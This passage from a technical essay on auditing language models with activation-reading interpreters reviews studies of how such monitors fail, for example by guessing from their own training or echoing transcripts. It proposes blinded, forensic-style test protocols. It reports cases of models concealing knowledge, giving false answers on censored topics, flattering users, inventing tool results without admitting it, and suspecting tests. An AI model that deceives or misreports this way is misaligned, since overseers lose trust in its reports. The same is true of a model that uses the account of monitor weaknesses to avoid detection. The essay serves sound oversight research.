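- It reconstructed the prompt from the activations and drew the obvious conclusion, which is text inversion.

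The auditor learns something new only if the interpreter detected the suppression. Text inversion uses the activations, but only to recover text the auditor already has.

A separate interpreter can take all the same shortcuts as a copy of the subject. Llama has also learned about Tiananmen, and a leading question can suggest an answer to any model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* even trains its Qwen interpreter to reconstruct text. Separate weights do change which facts the interpreter can bring in. A copy mostly shares the subject's parametric knowledge, while a model from another family may know things the subject never learned and attribute them to the subject.

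### When the two models know different facts

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) measured how much interpreters rely on such shortcuts. (This is not the Li who compared interpreters for Llama-3.1-8B.) The researchers tested Patchscopes and a fine-tuned LatentQA interpreter on a benchmark that the makers of both methods had used. The subject processes a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the interpreter has to name the country's currency from the activations. As a baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary chat model the text and the question, without the activations.

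| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA interpreter, with activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 38% | 27% |
| Chat model, with text only | 64% | 68% |

Reading the activations gave no advantage over reading text reconstructed from them. To test whether text inversion could explain the interpreters' success, the researchers trained another model to reconstruct the subject's input from its layer-15 activations. An ordinary Llama that answered from these reconstructions averaged 64%, compared with 61% for the LatentQA interpreter at the same layer.

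This benchmark can't show whether an answer comes from the subject's activations or the interpreter's own training, because both models can name the currency of the United States. Li and colleagues therefore invented people, gave each one a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained only the subject on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes suggested by each person's name. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third they made up the attributes as well as the people. The LatentQA interpreter named the right country 72% of the time in the stereotyped version, 3% in the shuffled one and 0% in the made-up one. For subjects trained on the shuffled biographies, the interpreter's answers fit the stereotypes better than the facts in those biographies.

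The zeros may overstate the problem. An interpreter that has never seen a made-up country might fail to name it even if it detected something in the activation. The NLAs in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* named concealed words such as "moon" without having learned the secret in training. Interpreters can therefore read some things only the subject knows, at least when they already have a word for them.

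The reverse experiment is more worrying for auditors. The researchers trained the interpreter, but not the subject, on invented biographies, so the interpreter could not have read the answers from the subject's activations. The LatentQA interpreter's accuracy still ranged from 12% to 45% across attributes. When both models had trained on the biographies, it ranged from 15% to 33%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for part of both results, but training the subject on the biographies made no visible difference.

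Li and colleagues also trained a separate interpreter, Ministral, to answer questions from Llama's activations. It scored between 0% and 20% on the six kinds of fact in the original benchmark, while Llama itself scored between 41% and 84%. Ministral probably did poorly because it had no translation module, since later work with such modules did far better.

An auditor can make text inversion visible by having one model reconstruct the text and another answer questions about it. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter to turn an activation into text without being given a question. A second model answers from that text alone, so the auditor can check whether the text supports the answer. With Qwen3-4B as the interpreter and Llama-3.1-8B as the subject, this method scored 0.624 out of 1 on questions about short texts. The best interpreter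 that answered questions directly, a copy of Llama, scored 0.492.

The comparison is probably biased towards the new method, because the model that judged the answers had also provided the method's training reward. More than a third of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. The method is designed only to recover the subject's input, so it can't be expected to find a motive that the input doesn't mention.

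### How released oracles did on safety tasks

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the Qwen3 oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released. About half of the free-text answers were too vague to check. When the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles gave confident, made-up answers.

The researchers designed three tasks in which reconstructing the nearby text wouldn't help, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all of them:

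- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the subject's answer before the subject had written any of it. It produced the same few numbers whatever the problem.
- **Flattery.** The subject changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from ordinary reasoning.
- **Missing information.** The subject worked on puzzles that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact. Fragments such as "That means we only need to" occurred in both cases, with the same words but different activations behind them. For 53 of 54 fragments, the oracle gave the same classification in both cases.

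The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a subject was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited an earlier step to change the reason, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated words from the text just before the activations.

The Tiananmen example comes from their case study of censored topics. Qwen3-32B's weights contain facts about Tiananmen and the persecution of Falun Gong, but the model refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen3, and its weights contain these facts too. It sometimes revealed more when it received no activations, apparently because training it to answer questions had weakened its censorship. An auditor who ran it only with activations would have attributed facts from the oracle's weights to the activations.

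The oracles showed some ability on tasks closer to their training. They could predict the words next to an activation, and they could detect slight steering of the subject before it affected the subject's text. When choosing among four reasons for a change in reasoning, they got 66% right, compared with 47% for a model given only the same few words of text, but that test had just 15 questions.

Bauer and colleagues argue that much of the failure on flattery comes from how the answers are scored. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which puts their accuracy near 50% even if they give "Yes" a higher probability in the right cases. On a similar task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83, so it usually ranked flattering cases above ordinary ones.

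An interpreter's score also depends on how many activations it receives. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a subject was about to backtrack, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed about 20 activations to match Qwen3-8B reading the full text. An auditor should therefore vary both the scoring and the number of activations before concluding that an interpreter can't read something.

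The researchers' improved training raised the score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. The more specific answers at first contained more false claims, but the score for avoiding false claims then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as the researchers added their other changes. The oracle also improved noticeably on a test where the words stay the same and only the earlier context differs, much like the test with missing information. That improvement is better evidence that the oracle reads the activations than a higher overall score would be.

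They also trained a model on the same tasks, giving it the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence, but the result is a reason to include a text-only model in any test.

### What an oracle's confidence is worth

An auditor might try to spot guesses by asking the oracle how sure it is. Torrielli and colleagues tested this on the secret-word game with four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method. They compared a confidence score that the oracle wrote down, the agreement among 20 sampled answers, and the probabilities they calculated for each of the 20 possible words in a forced choice. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one.

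| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, written number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' written confidence numbers were useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Forced choice worked best because the oracles often had information that their free-text answers left out. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle picked the right word under forced choice.

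Forced choice requires a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown motive doesn't have. The best substitute is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, the oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but this excluded four fifths of the cases.

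Agreement among an oracle's repeated answers shows that it is consistent, whether it reads the activations or guesses. An oracle that has learned about Chinese censorship might answer yes to the Tiananmen question 20 times out of 20 without any activations. Confidence scores can help an auditor choose among an interpreter's answers only after tests have shown that the interpreter reads the activations.

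### A sequence of five tests

The auditor should choose the questions, the scoring and the pass marks before running any of these tests, and keep the prompt and sampling settings the same throughout.

| Test | What the interpreter receives | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No activation | The usual prompt with nothing added at the placeholders | Accuracy is lower than with activations, by more than sampling error can explain |
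| 2. Random activation | A random vector of the usual length | Accuracy is no better than with no activation, and the interpreter does not keep reporting the suspected behaviour |
| 3. Activation from another context | An activation from a case with a different correct answer | The interpreter's answer changes to fit the new case |
| 4. Planted secret | Activations from several model organisms with different secrets | The interpreter names each secret far more often for the organism that has it than for the others |
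| 5. Text-only reader | Activations as usual, while a strong model gets only the transcript | The interpreter is more accurate than the reader, or finds true things that the reader misses |

**No activation.** The auditor runs the interpreter without an activation to measure how well it can answer from its own knowledge and the question. Jakkli and colleagues recommend this as a standard check. In the secret-word game, the oracle's input without activations is the same for all 20 words, so the auditor already knows it can be right at most one time in 20. For yes-or-no questions, the auditor has to measure the baseline, ideally with the possible answers in both orders, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. An NLA takes a vector and no question, so the auditor can give it the average activation instead.

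**Random activation.** Interpreters always receive an activation in training, so a low score on the first test could just mean that they behave strangely without one. A random vector keeps the usual format but contains no information about the case. If the interpreter reports deception when given random vectors, it may be reacting to any unusual input.

The auditor can start by giving the interpreter activations from unrelated conversations. A harder and more informative test compares activations taken from identical words with different earlier context. An interpreter that only recovers the nearby words and guesses from them would give the same answer for both.

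Even when an interpreter's descriptions fit the right conversation every time, they can still get the details wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent rivals that falsified one, two or four of its claims, it won only 56% to 64% of the time, where 50% is chance.

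**Planted secret.** The auditor should make the organisms after training the interpreter, so that the interpreter can't have learned their secrets. If the interpreter began as a copy of an organism, it may produce the secret from its own weights instead of the activations, so it needs the clean-model control described earlier. Using several secrets reveals words that the interpreter produces regardless of the secret. For example, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Blasi Núñez and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B subjects that had other secrets.

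Passing a test on one set of model organisms may be weak evidence that an interpreter will pass on another. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how well interpretability tools detect a planted trait depends strongly on how researchers trained the organism. Planted secrets may also be easier to find than the causes of natural behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out that these causes are often ordinary parts of the prompt.

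Besides planting secrets, an auditor can test the interpreter on misbehaviour that arises without special training. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented a result and didn't admit it. They checked whether NLA descriptions indicated that the result was made up. The false-positive rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. But results varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

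The text-only reader should be the strongest model available, because a weak one can make the interpreter seem more useful than it is. Qwen3-8B may have had this effect in Bazzani and Mossing's tests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour.

Their larger experiment shows that a reading can make an auditor less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether an edit to the prompt would change Gemma's behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.793 with the transcript alone and 0.654 when it could also consult an NLA. In one case, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from another tool's default setting, but the NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which misled the model judging the case.

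An interpreter that fails only this last test may still be reading the activations, but its output gives the auditor no information beyond what is in the transcript. This is a serious problem if the auditor has the full transcript. It is less serious if the auditor wants to know whether a particular activation encodes some fact.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor asks an oracle 400 yes-or-no questions about whether a subject is concealing something, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. The oracle gets 280 right, or 70%, with activations. Without them it gets 220 right, or 55%, which is above the 50% expected from coin flips because some answers can be guessed from the questions alone. Only the difference of 15 percentage points between the two scores is evidence that the oracle reads the activations.

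Since the oracle answered the same questions twice, the auditor can compare the answers one by one.

| | Right without activations | Wrong without activations |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with activations** | 190 | 90 |
| **Wrong with activations** | 30 | 90 |

The activations corrected 90 answers and spoiled 30. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{90-30}{400} = 0.15, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{90+30-(90-30)^2/400}}{400} \approx 0.026,$$

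which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 20 points. The oracle passes the first test. With only 40 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −1 to 31 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out that the activations made no difference.

Suppose the oracle also scores 54% with random activations, and when it receives an activation from a case with the opposite answer, its reply fits the new case 68% of the time. It passes these tests too. A strong model with only the transcripts then scores 66%. The oracle's replies depend on the activations, but it is only 4 points more accurate than a model without them, and the auditor would need more questions to tell whether even that difference is real.

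The same comparison helps the auditor judge individual answers. The activations changed the oracle's answer to 120 questions, and the new answer was right 75% of the time. For the other 280, the oracle gave the same answer with and without them, so the auditor can't tell whether it read that answer or guessed it. If the oracle reports concealment in a case that matters, the auditor should ask again without the activation. If the answer is still yes, the oracle's report adds little evidence to the suspicion that prompted the question.

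## Deciding what the interpreter sees, and in what order

If an oracle reports concealment whether or not it is given an activation, its answer probably comes from the question. The auditor can remove the suspicion of concealment from the question, but whoever chooses the activations, reads the descriptions or scores them may still know about it. Forensic laboratories have procedures for deciding which facts each examiner receives and when. Most of these procedures can also be used in audits, although few studies have tested whether they work.

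### Facts the task needs

Under the rule of task relevance, examiners receive only the information they need for their task. For comparing fingerprints, Dror lists the ridge detail, the surface that held the print and the technique that lifted it. A confession isn't on the list; it is important evidence of guilt, but it can't change the ridges, and the court will hear about it anyway. In practice, over 40% of formal requests for a fingerprint examination mention the suspect's criminal history.

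Which information is relevant depends on the task. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, note that the type of crime is very relevant to an analyst of bloodstain patterns but not to a fingerprint examiner. An interpreter's task is to describe an activation, so it needs the vector and, if it is an oracle, the layer number and a question. It doesn't need the transcript, the developer's name or the behaviour that the auditor suspects, though the auditor may need all of these to reach a verdict.

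Examiners sometimes need information that can also bias them. A fingerprint examiner can't compare prints without seeing the suspect's, but seeing Mayfield's print changed what Terry Green saw in the latent print. A handwriting examiner can't avoid reading the words, even if their content is biasing. For such cases, forensic scientists have proposed hiding which sample is the suspect's or controlling when the examiner sees that sample.

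### Evidence line-ups

An evidence line-up resembles a police line-up. The examiner compares the print from the crime scene with several others. One is the suspect's, and the rest, called fillers, come from people known to be innocent. The examiner doesn't know which print is the suspect's, so rumours about the suspect can't bias the examiner toward it. Fillers also expose mistakes, because any match with a filler must be wrong.

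*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 347 undergraduates and then on 105 forensic science students. Each participant judged eight latent prints, four of which came from the suspect. Some participants compared each latent print with the suspect's print alone, and others with the suspect's print and three similar fillers.

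| | Undergraduates, suspect's print alone | Undergraduates, line-up | Forensic students, suspect's print alone | Forensic students, line-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly matched the suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Wrongly matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Correctly answered "no match" | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

The line-up made a match with the suspect more trustworthy. Among undergraduates, 74% of such matches were correct, compared with 65% when they saw the suspect's print alone. But participants didn't become more careful. When the suspect was innocent, undergraduates declared a match 73% of the time with a four-print line-up, compared with 36% with a single print. Most of the wrong matches in the line-up were to fillers rather than the suspect. The line-up also made participants worse at clearing an innocent suspect.

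Rath and colleagues expected the line-up to reduce overconfidence, since participants learned of their mistake whenever they picked a filler. But these participants' confidence in a match exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points, compared with less than one point for undergraduates who saw a single print. The main argument for line-ups is that they protect against biasing context, which the experiment didn't test because it gave participants no case information.

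An auditor can put a suspected activation in a line-up with other activations, called fillers. The fillers should come from the same layer and the same kind of token, in conversations on similar subjects where the model has nothing to conceal. If the suspected activation comes from a heated exchange and the fillers come from recipes, the difference in content is enough to identify it.

The audit can avoid one weakness of the fingerprint version, which made participants choose among four similar prints. Even when the suspect's print matched, undergraduates picked a filler 41% of the time. In the audit, an interpreter can describe each activation in a separate run, and a grader can judge each description separately and flag any number of them, so similar activations don't compete with one another. Nobody has tested whether this recovers the matches lost to fillers.

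The fillers also let the auditor estimate a false-alarm rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used ordinary conversations this way when they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted, and both were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of test transcripts. Without the ordinary transcripts, these figures would be hard to interpret, because each transcript has 50 chances to produce a false alarm. If each description has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, about 5% of transcripts will count by accident.

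Their study of language switching comes close to testing whether the descriptions identify the right answer among several. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The researchers counted how often the descriptions of five such transcripts mentioned each language. Mentions of the language the model was about to use appeared well before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer that just tended to bring up foreign languages would have mentioned the wrong ones too.

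Line-ups can also test the people and programs that read the descriptions. Albright and colleagues describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center set out to mix fake evidence with known answers into its casework, so that examiners don't know when they are being tested. An auditor can do the same by adding a few activations from model organisms, which are models that researchers have planted secrets in. If the grader misses those secrets, its failure to find one in the subject is little evidence that the subject has none.

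### Linear sequential unmasking

The other remedy controls the order in which the examiner receives information. Forensic scientists proposed this approach, called sequential unmasking, for DNA evidence in 2008. The examiner analyses and documents the crime-scene sample before seeing the suspect's profile. The examiner may later change any part of that analysis but must record the changes.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a biased change makes the bias visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also requires examiners to record how confident they are in each initial judgment, and it restricts later changes. They suggest several possible restrictions:

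- The laboratory limits changes to a certain number, or to a certain share of the analysis.
- Examiners may add to the first analysis but not delete from it.
- Examiners may revise tentative judgments fairly freely. Reversing a confident one requires a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory forbids it altogether.

In the Mayfield case, Green revised five of the seven points he had marked before seeing Mayfield's print, so a rule limiting revisions to, say, one third of the points would have stopped him. He had marked those seven for a computer search, though, and a full analysis would have included more. A ban on deletions would have had less effect, because the five points that matched nothing on Daoud's finger were additions.

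In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded the method to cover work that involves no comparison with a suspect's sample, such as autopsies and digital forensics. Their version, LSU-E, orders information by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly the information might push an examiner towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning varies with the beliefs and knowledge of the person interpreting it. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. Examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Dror says jurors should therefore hear an audio recording before they read the transcript, since the transcript shapes what they hear.

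Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet. Someone rates each item from 1 to 5, and items with low ratings come first. The table gives some of their suggested ratings, which are based on published experiments.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a computer search for fingerprints | 4 | 4 | 3 |
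| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Which side hired the expert | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Ideally, a case manager who does not examine the evidence keeps irrelevant items away from the examiner. For computer rankings, a colleague runs the search and shuffles the candidates, and the examiner compares them without knowing the rankings. The examiner then sees the rankings and has to justify any change of opinion. Laboratories could also set a cut-off above which an item never reaches the examiner, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues do not specify its value.

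The three criteria can favor different orders. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse, given a video of the police interview, a verbatim transcript and the suspect's written statement. The researchers read LSU-E as putting the video first, then the transcript, then the statement. Only 16 chose that order, while 19 would have read the transcript first and then watched the video. Some thought the child's visible emotions would bias them. The video is the more objective record but possibly also the more biasing one, and LSU-E has no rule for weighing one criterion against another.

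Auditors face the same conflict. A transcript of the subject's conversation is more objective than an interpreter's description, which may contain confabulations. But the transcript is also more likely to bias auditors, because a suspicious transcript will influence how anyone interprets a vague description. The order should depend on the description's purpose. If it is supposed to provide evidence beyond the transcript, auditors have to interpret it before they see the transcript.

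### What the trials show

Researchers recommended sequencing before they had tested it much. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2024) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 lay participants assessed how likely a fictitious offender was to reoffend, first with a standard scoring tool and then by their own judgment. One group received only the information the tool required. A second also received irrelevant details before using the tool, and a third received them afterwards.

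The irrelevant details biased the final judgments, whether participants received them early or late. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would have excluded irrelevant information, that participants, unlike real experts, learned the correct score after using a tool, and that the design couldn't trace how judgments changed. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, reply that irrelevant facts do reach experts in their field, because those experts often have little guidance on what is relevant. They explain that they gave participants the correct score so that everyone started from the same point. They agree that future studies should test experts and the other parts of LSU-E, such as documenting changes.

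The objection about exclusion is a good one, but the result still matters to auditors. All the participants knew the correct score before giving their final judgment, and the late details swayed them anyway. Sequencing may therefore protect an early judgment but not the final one. An audit report should give the blind reading in its original form alongside the conclusion the auditor reached after seeing everything, because giving only that conclusion loses most of the benefit of sequencing.

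Recording an early judgment may itself bias the final one. Otgaar and colleagues cite an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then affected their final verdict. This might also happen to an agent that works through the whole case in one long conversation, but not to an interpreter that gets each question in a fresh run.

Laboratories also object that someone has to act as case manager, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues found relatively few published first-hand accounts of how to run the procedure. They also report that mock jurors give more weight to experts who followed such procedures. That extra weight is desirable only if the procedures work, and sequencing did not reduce bias in Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment.

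### Who can work blind

The suspicion can enter an activation audit through at least three parties: the interpreter, the agent or person who questions it, and the grader who decides what the answers mean.

The interpreter is the easiest to blind because the auditor controls its prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare reading a verbalizer's descriptions with asking the subject afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. When asked, the subject could draw on the whole conversation and combine clues it had not combined while writing its reply. They suspect that a verbalizer given a single activation is less able to make such inferences.

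They also give unprompted descriptions more weight than answers to questions. The verbalizer described a user as Russian before anyone had mentioned Russian to it, and the researchers doubt they would have thought to ask. The ten-point shifts in their oracles' scores came from changes as simple as replacing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which supplies a motive. The researchers had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, so better oracles may be less sensitive to wording.

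An oracle can make up an explanation even when the question is neutral. In a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained the assistant's answer with a story about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such errors harder to recognise than a verbalizer's, because the oracle builds its answers around the question.

Oracles often give vague answers to open questions, so an auditor may have to ask more specific ones. The auditor can list the suspected answer among other plausible ones, such as "the user's nationality", "a length limit", "how the answer will be graded" and "none of these", and vary their order. Alternatively, the auditor can ask the same leading question about every activation in the line-up. If the oracle answers yes for the fillers almost as often as for the suspected activations, the question is causing most of the yes answers.

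Blinding the interpreter doesn't always blind the person who reads its output. Verbalizers sometimes quote whole sentences from the subject's text, so a reader who has never seen the transcript may still learn what the conversation was about. A filler on a similar topic helps here too, because the reader then can't tell from the topic alone which description comes from the suspected case.

The questioner may have relevant knowledge from outside the audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate their Haiku 3.5 model organism because it lacked knowledge of the paper that introduced the organism. An agent that recognised the case could have produced the right answer without any tools. Later models are more likely to have been trained on that paper, so a published test case probably becomes less useful over time.

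Their agents also had expectations about where to look. Some could search all of the organism's training data, and others only the pretraining data, which contained the invented Oxford documents. The second group did better. The agents with all the data mainly searched the later training stages, apparently because they assumed that misbehaviour starts there. The others often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

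Withholding data from later stages helped because the documents were somewhere else. A real auditor can't know that in advance, so this result doesn't mean that auditors should withhold it. It is safer to write a search plan before the agent starts, covering every stage. Dror similarly advises investigators to form their own hypothesis from the evidence before hearing anyone else's, and to consider several.

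The questioner usually also chooses which activations to read. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Choosing at random keeps the auditor from reading only the passages that look incriminating, but it can miss a lot. In a test where the subject could blackmail an engineer, the subject mentioned suspecting a test in its writing more often than readings of 50 random activations revealed that suspicion. A sensible compromise is to use random positions for the blind reading and chosen positions later, and to report the two separately.

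The grader has to be told which behaviour is in question, because it needs to know what counts as evidence. It doesn't have to know which descriptions come from the suspected case, which model produced them or how earlier tools scored them. The auditor can also fix its standards in advance. For the Haiku audit, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader's instructions until it agreed with them, and then froze those instructions before grading all the runs. This keeps graders from changing the standard to fit later results, but a grader that knows which reports come from a favoured tool could still be lenient towards them.

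Asking people to ignore what they know is a poor substitute for blinding. Dror warns that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. Telling a language model to disregard the hypothesis may work no better, and the auditor can avoid this risk by leaving the hypothesis out of the prompt.

### A protocol for disclosure

A small team can combine these pieces into one procedure. It needs a case manager (a colleague or a script) and a reader (a person or a model). Before the procedure starts, the case manager writes down the hypothesis, the questions, the scoring rules and the method for choosing activations.

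1. The case manager mixes the suspected activations with controls from similar conversations and a few activations from model organisms, removes the labels and shuffles them.
2. The interpreter describes each activation several times, in fresh runs and without a question about the case.
3. The reader notes the main themes of each set of descriptions and a level of confidence. The case manager saves a dated copy that nobody can edit.
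4. The interpreter answers neutral questions, the same ones for every activation. The reader adds notes, and the case manager saves those too.
5. The reader receives the transcripts for all the activations, controls included, and marks the claims that are false.
6. The reader receives the hypothesis and may ask direct questions, again about all the activations. The record labels these answers as prompted.
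7. The case manager reveals which activations were controls, and the auditor compares the results at each stage.

An NLA suits step 2, and an oracle suits steps 4 and 6. A team with only an oracle can begin with an open request such as "Describe what the model is thinking about", though the answers may be vague.

Every change after step 3 goes into a log with the date, the new information and the reason. The reader may add interpretations but not delete them. Reversing a confident judgment requires another blind reader. The confidence numbers that oracles write are useless, so the reader should base confidence partly on how many of the repeated descriptions agree. If most of the notes are tentative, several examiners should assess the evidence independently before anyone sees the reference material, as Dror and colleagues advise for fingerprints.

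One of the Opus 4.6 cases shows why the log should keep both the early reading and the later one. A user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions referred to deception and incorrectness at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive.

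A reader who hadn't seen the transcript would reasonably have noted possible deception. At step 5, the same reader would learn that the figure was correct and the tool was wrong, and could add the milder interpretation. This is the best argument against withholding the transcript permanently, because the early reading alone would be alarming and probably mistaken. But the researchers knew the transcript when they interpreted the descriptions, and without a saved blind reading to compare against, it is hard to tell how much of their conclusion came from the descriptions.

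The controls add relatively little computation. Describing 50 activations once takes about 25,000 tokens, so one suspected transcript and four controls take about 125,000. Describing every token of a single 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million. The larger burdens are the case manager's time and the delay before the auditor can follow a promising lead, which may not be justified for an exploratory look at an unfamiliar model. An auditor who finds something without the protocol can still run it on fresh transcripts before reporting the finding as evidence.

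### Counting the transcript once

The order matters most when the auditor combines the reading with other evidence. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the subject is concealing something, $T$ the transcript and $R$ the interpreter's report of concealment. The odds after seeing both are

$$\frac{P(H\mid T,R)}{P(\neg H\mid T,R)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\cdot\frac{P(T\mid H)}{P(T\mid \neg H)}\cdot\frac{P(R\mid T,H)}{P(R\mid T,\neg H)}.$$

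The last factor measures what the report adds for someone who already has the transcript. Suppose that the prior odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The transcript is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true, and a blind report of concealment is four times as likely. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3\times 4=\frac{4}{3},$$

which is a probability of 57%. If the interpreter has seen the transcript and merely echoes it, the report would have been the same whether or not the hypothesis was true. The last factor is then 1, the odds are 1 to 3, and the probability is 25%. An auditor who treats the echo as a separate finding will believe that concealment is more likely than not when the evidence supports only one chance in four.

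Even if the interpreter repeats the transcript only some of the time, its reports become much weaker evidence. Suppose that when it reads the activation, it reports concealment in 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones. If half the time it ignores the activation and repeats the transcript's suggestion of concealment, it reports concealment in 90% of true cases and 60% of false ones. A report of concealment then multiplies the odds of concealment by 1.5 instead of 4.

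| What the interpreter does | Factor | Probability of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the activation and reports concealment | 4 | 57% |
| Echoes the transcript half the time and reports concealment | 1.5 | 33% |
| Always echoes the transcript | 1 | 25% |
| Reads the activation and reports no concealment | 1/4 | 8% |

The last row shows that a blind reading can also clear the subject, whereas an interpreter that always echoes a suspicious transcript can never reduce the suspicion.

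The auditor has to measure the factor of 4 on cases whose transcripts look about equally suspicious. If the controls were all harmless recipes, an interpreter that only reconstructs the text would report concealment for the suspicious conversations and nothing for the recipes, and its reports would seem to be strong evidence. On transcripts that look alike, the same interpreter would do no better than chance. This check is necessary even when the interpreter isn't shown the transcript, because it can recover much of the text from the activation.

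### What blinding can't remove

Blinding withholds only the context that someone would otherwise supply during the audit. It doesn't change what a model learned in training, so a verbalizer made from the Haiku 3.5 organism could still mention reward-model bias from memory. The agents that searched the wrong training data also held their assumption before they started.

Omissions are even harder to fix by blinding. The oracle that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on the "leaf" subject rarely named "leaf", even when asked directly for a secret word. Removing that question would only have taken away a hint. Controls from other conversations would not have exposed the failure either, since a reading that omits the secret looks much like a reading of a model that has none. A planted secret would reveal the failure only if the oracle also failed to name that secret. The auditor needs an interpreter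 with a different training history to find such an omission.

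## Having a second interpreter check the first

When the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings, a verifier and a unit chief both confirmed the mistake. A second interpreter can likewise approve a wrong reading of a model's activations. Hiding the first interpreter's answer stops the second from copying it, but the second may still make the same mistake on its own.

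### Verifiers who know the answer

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, found only one study that had tested verification, in which a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. The study compared reviews of European casework in which the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion with reviews in which the second examiner didn't. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, second examiners disagreed with 12.5% of the conclusions they knew beforehand and 42.3% of those they didn't.

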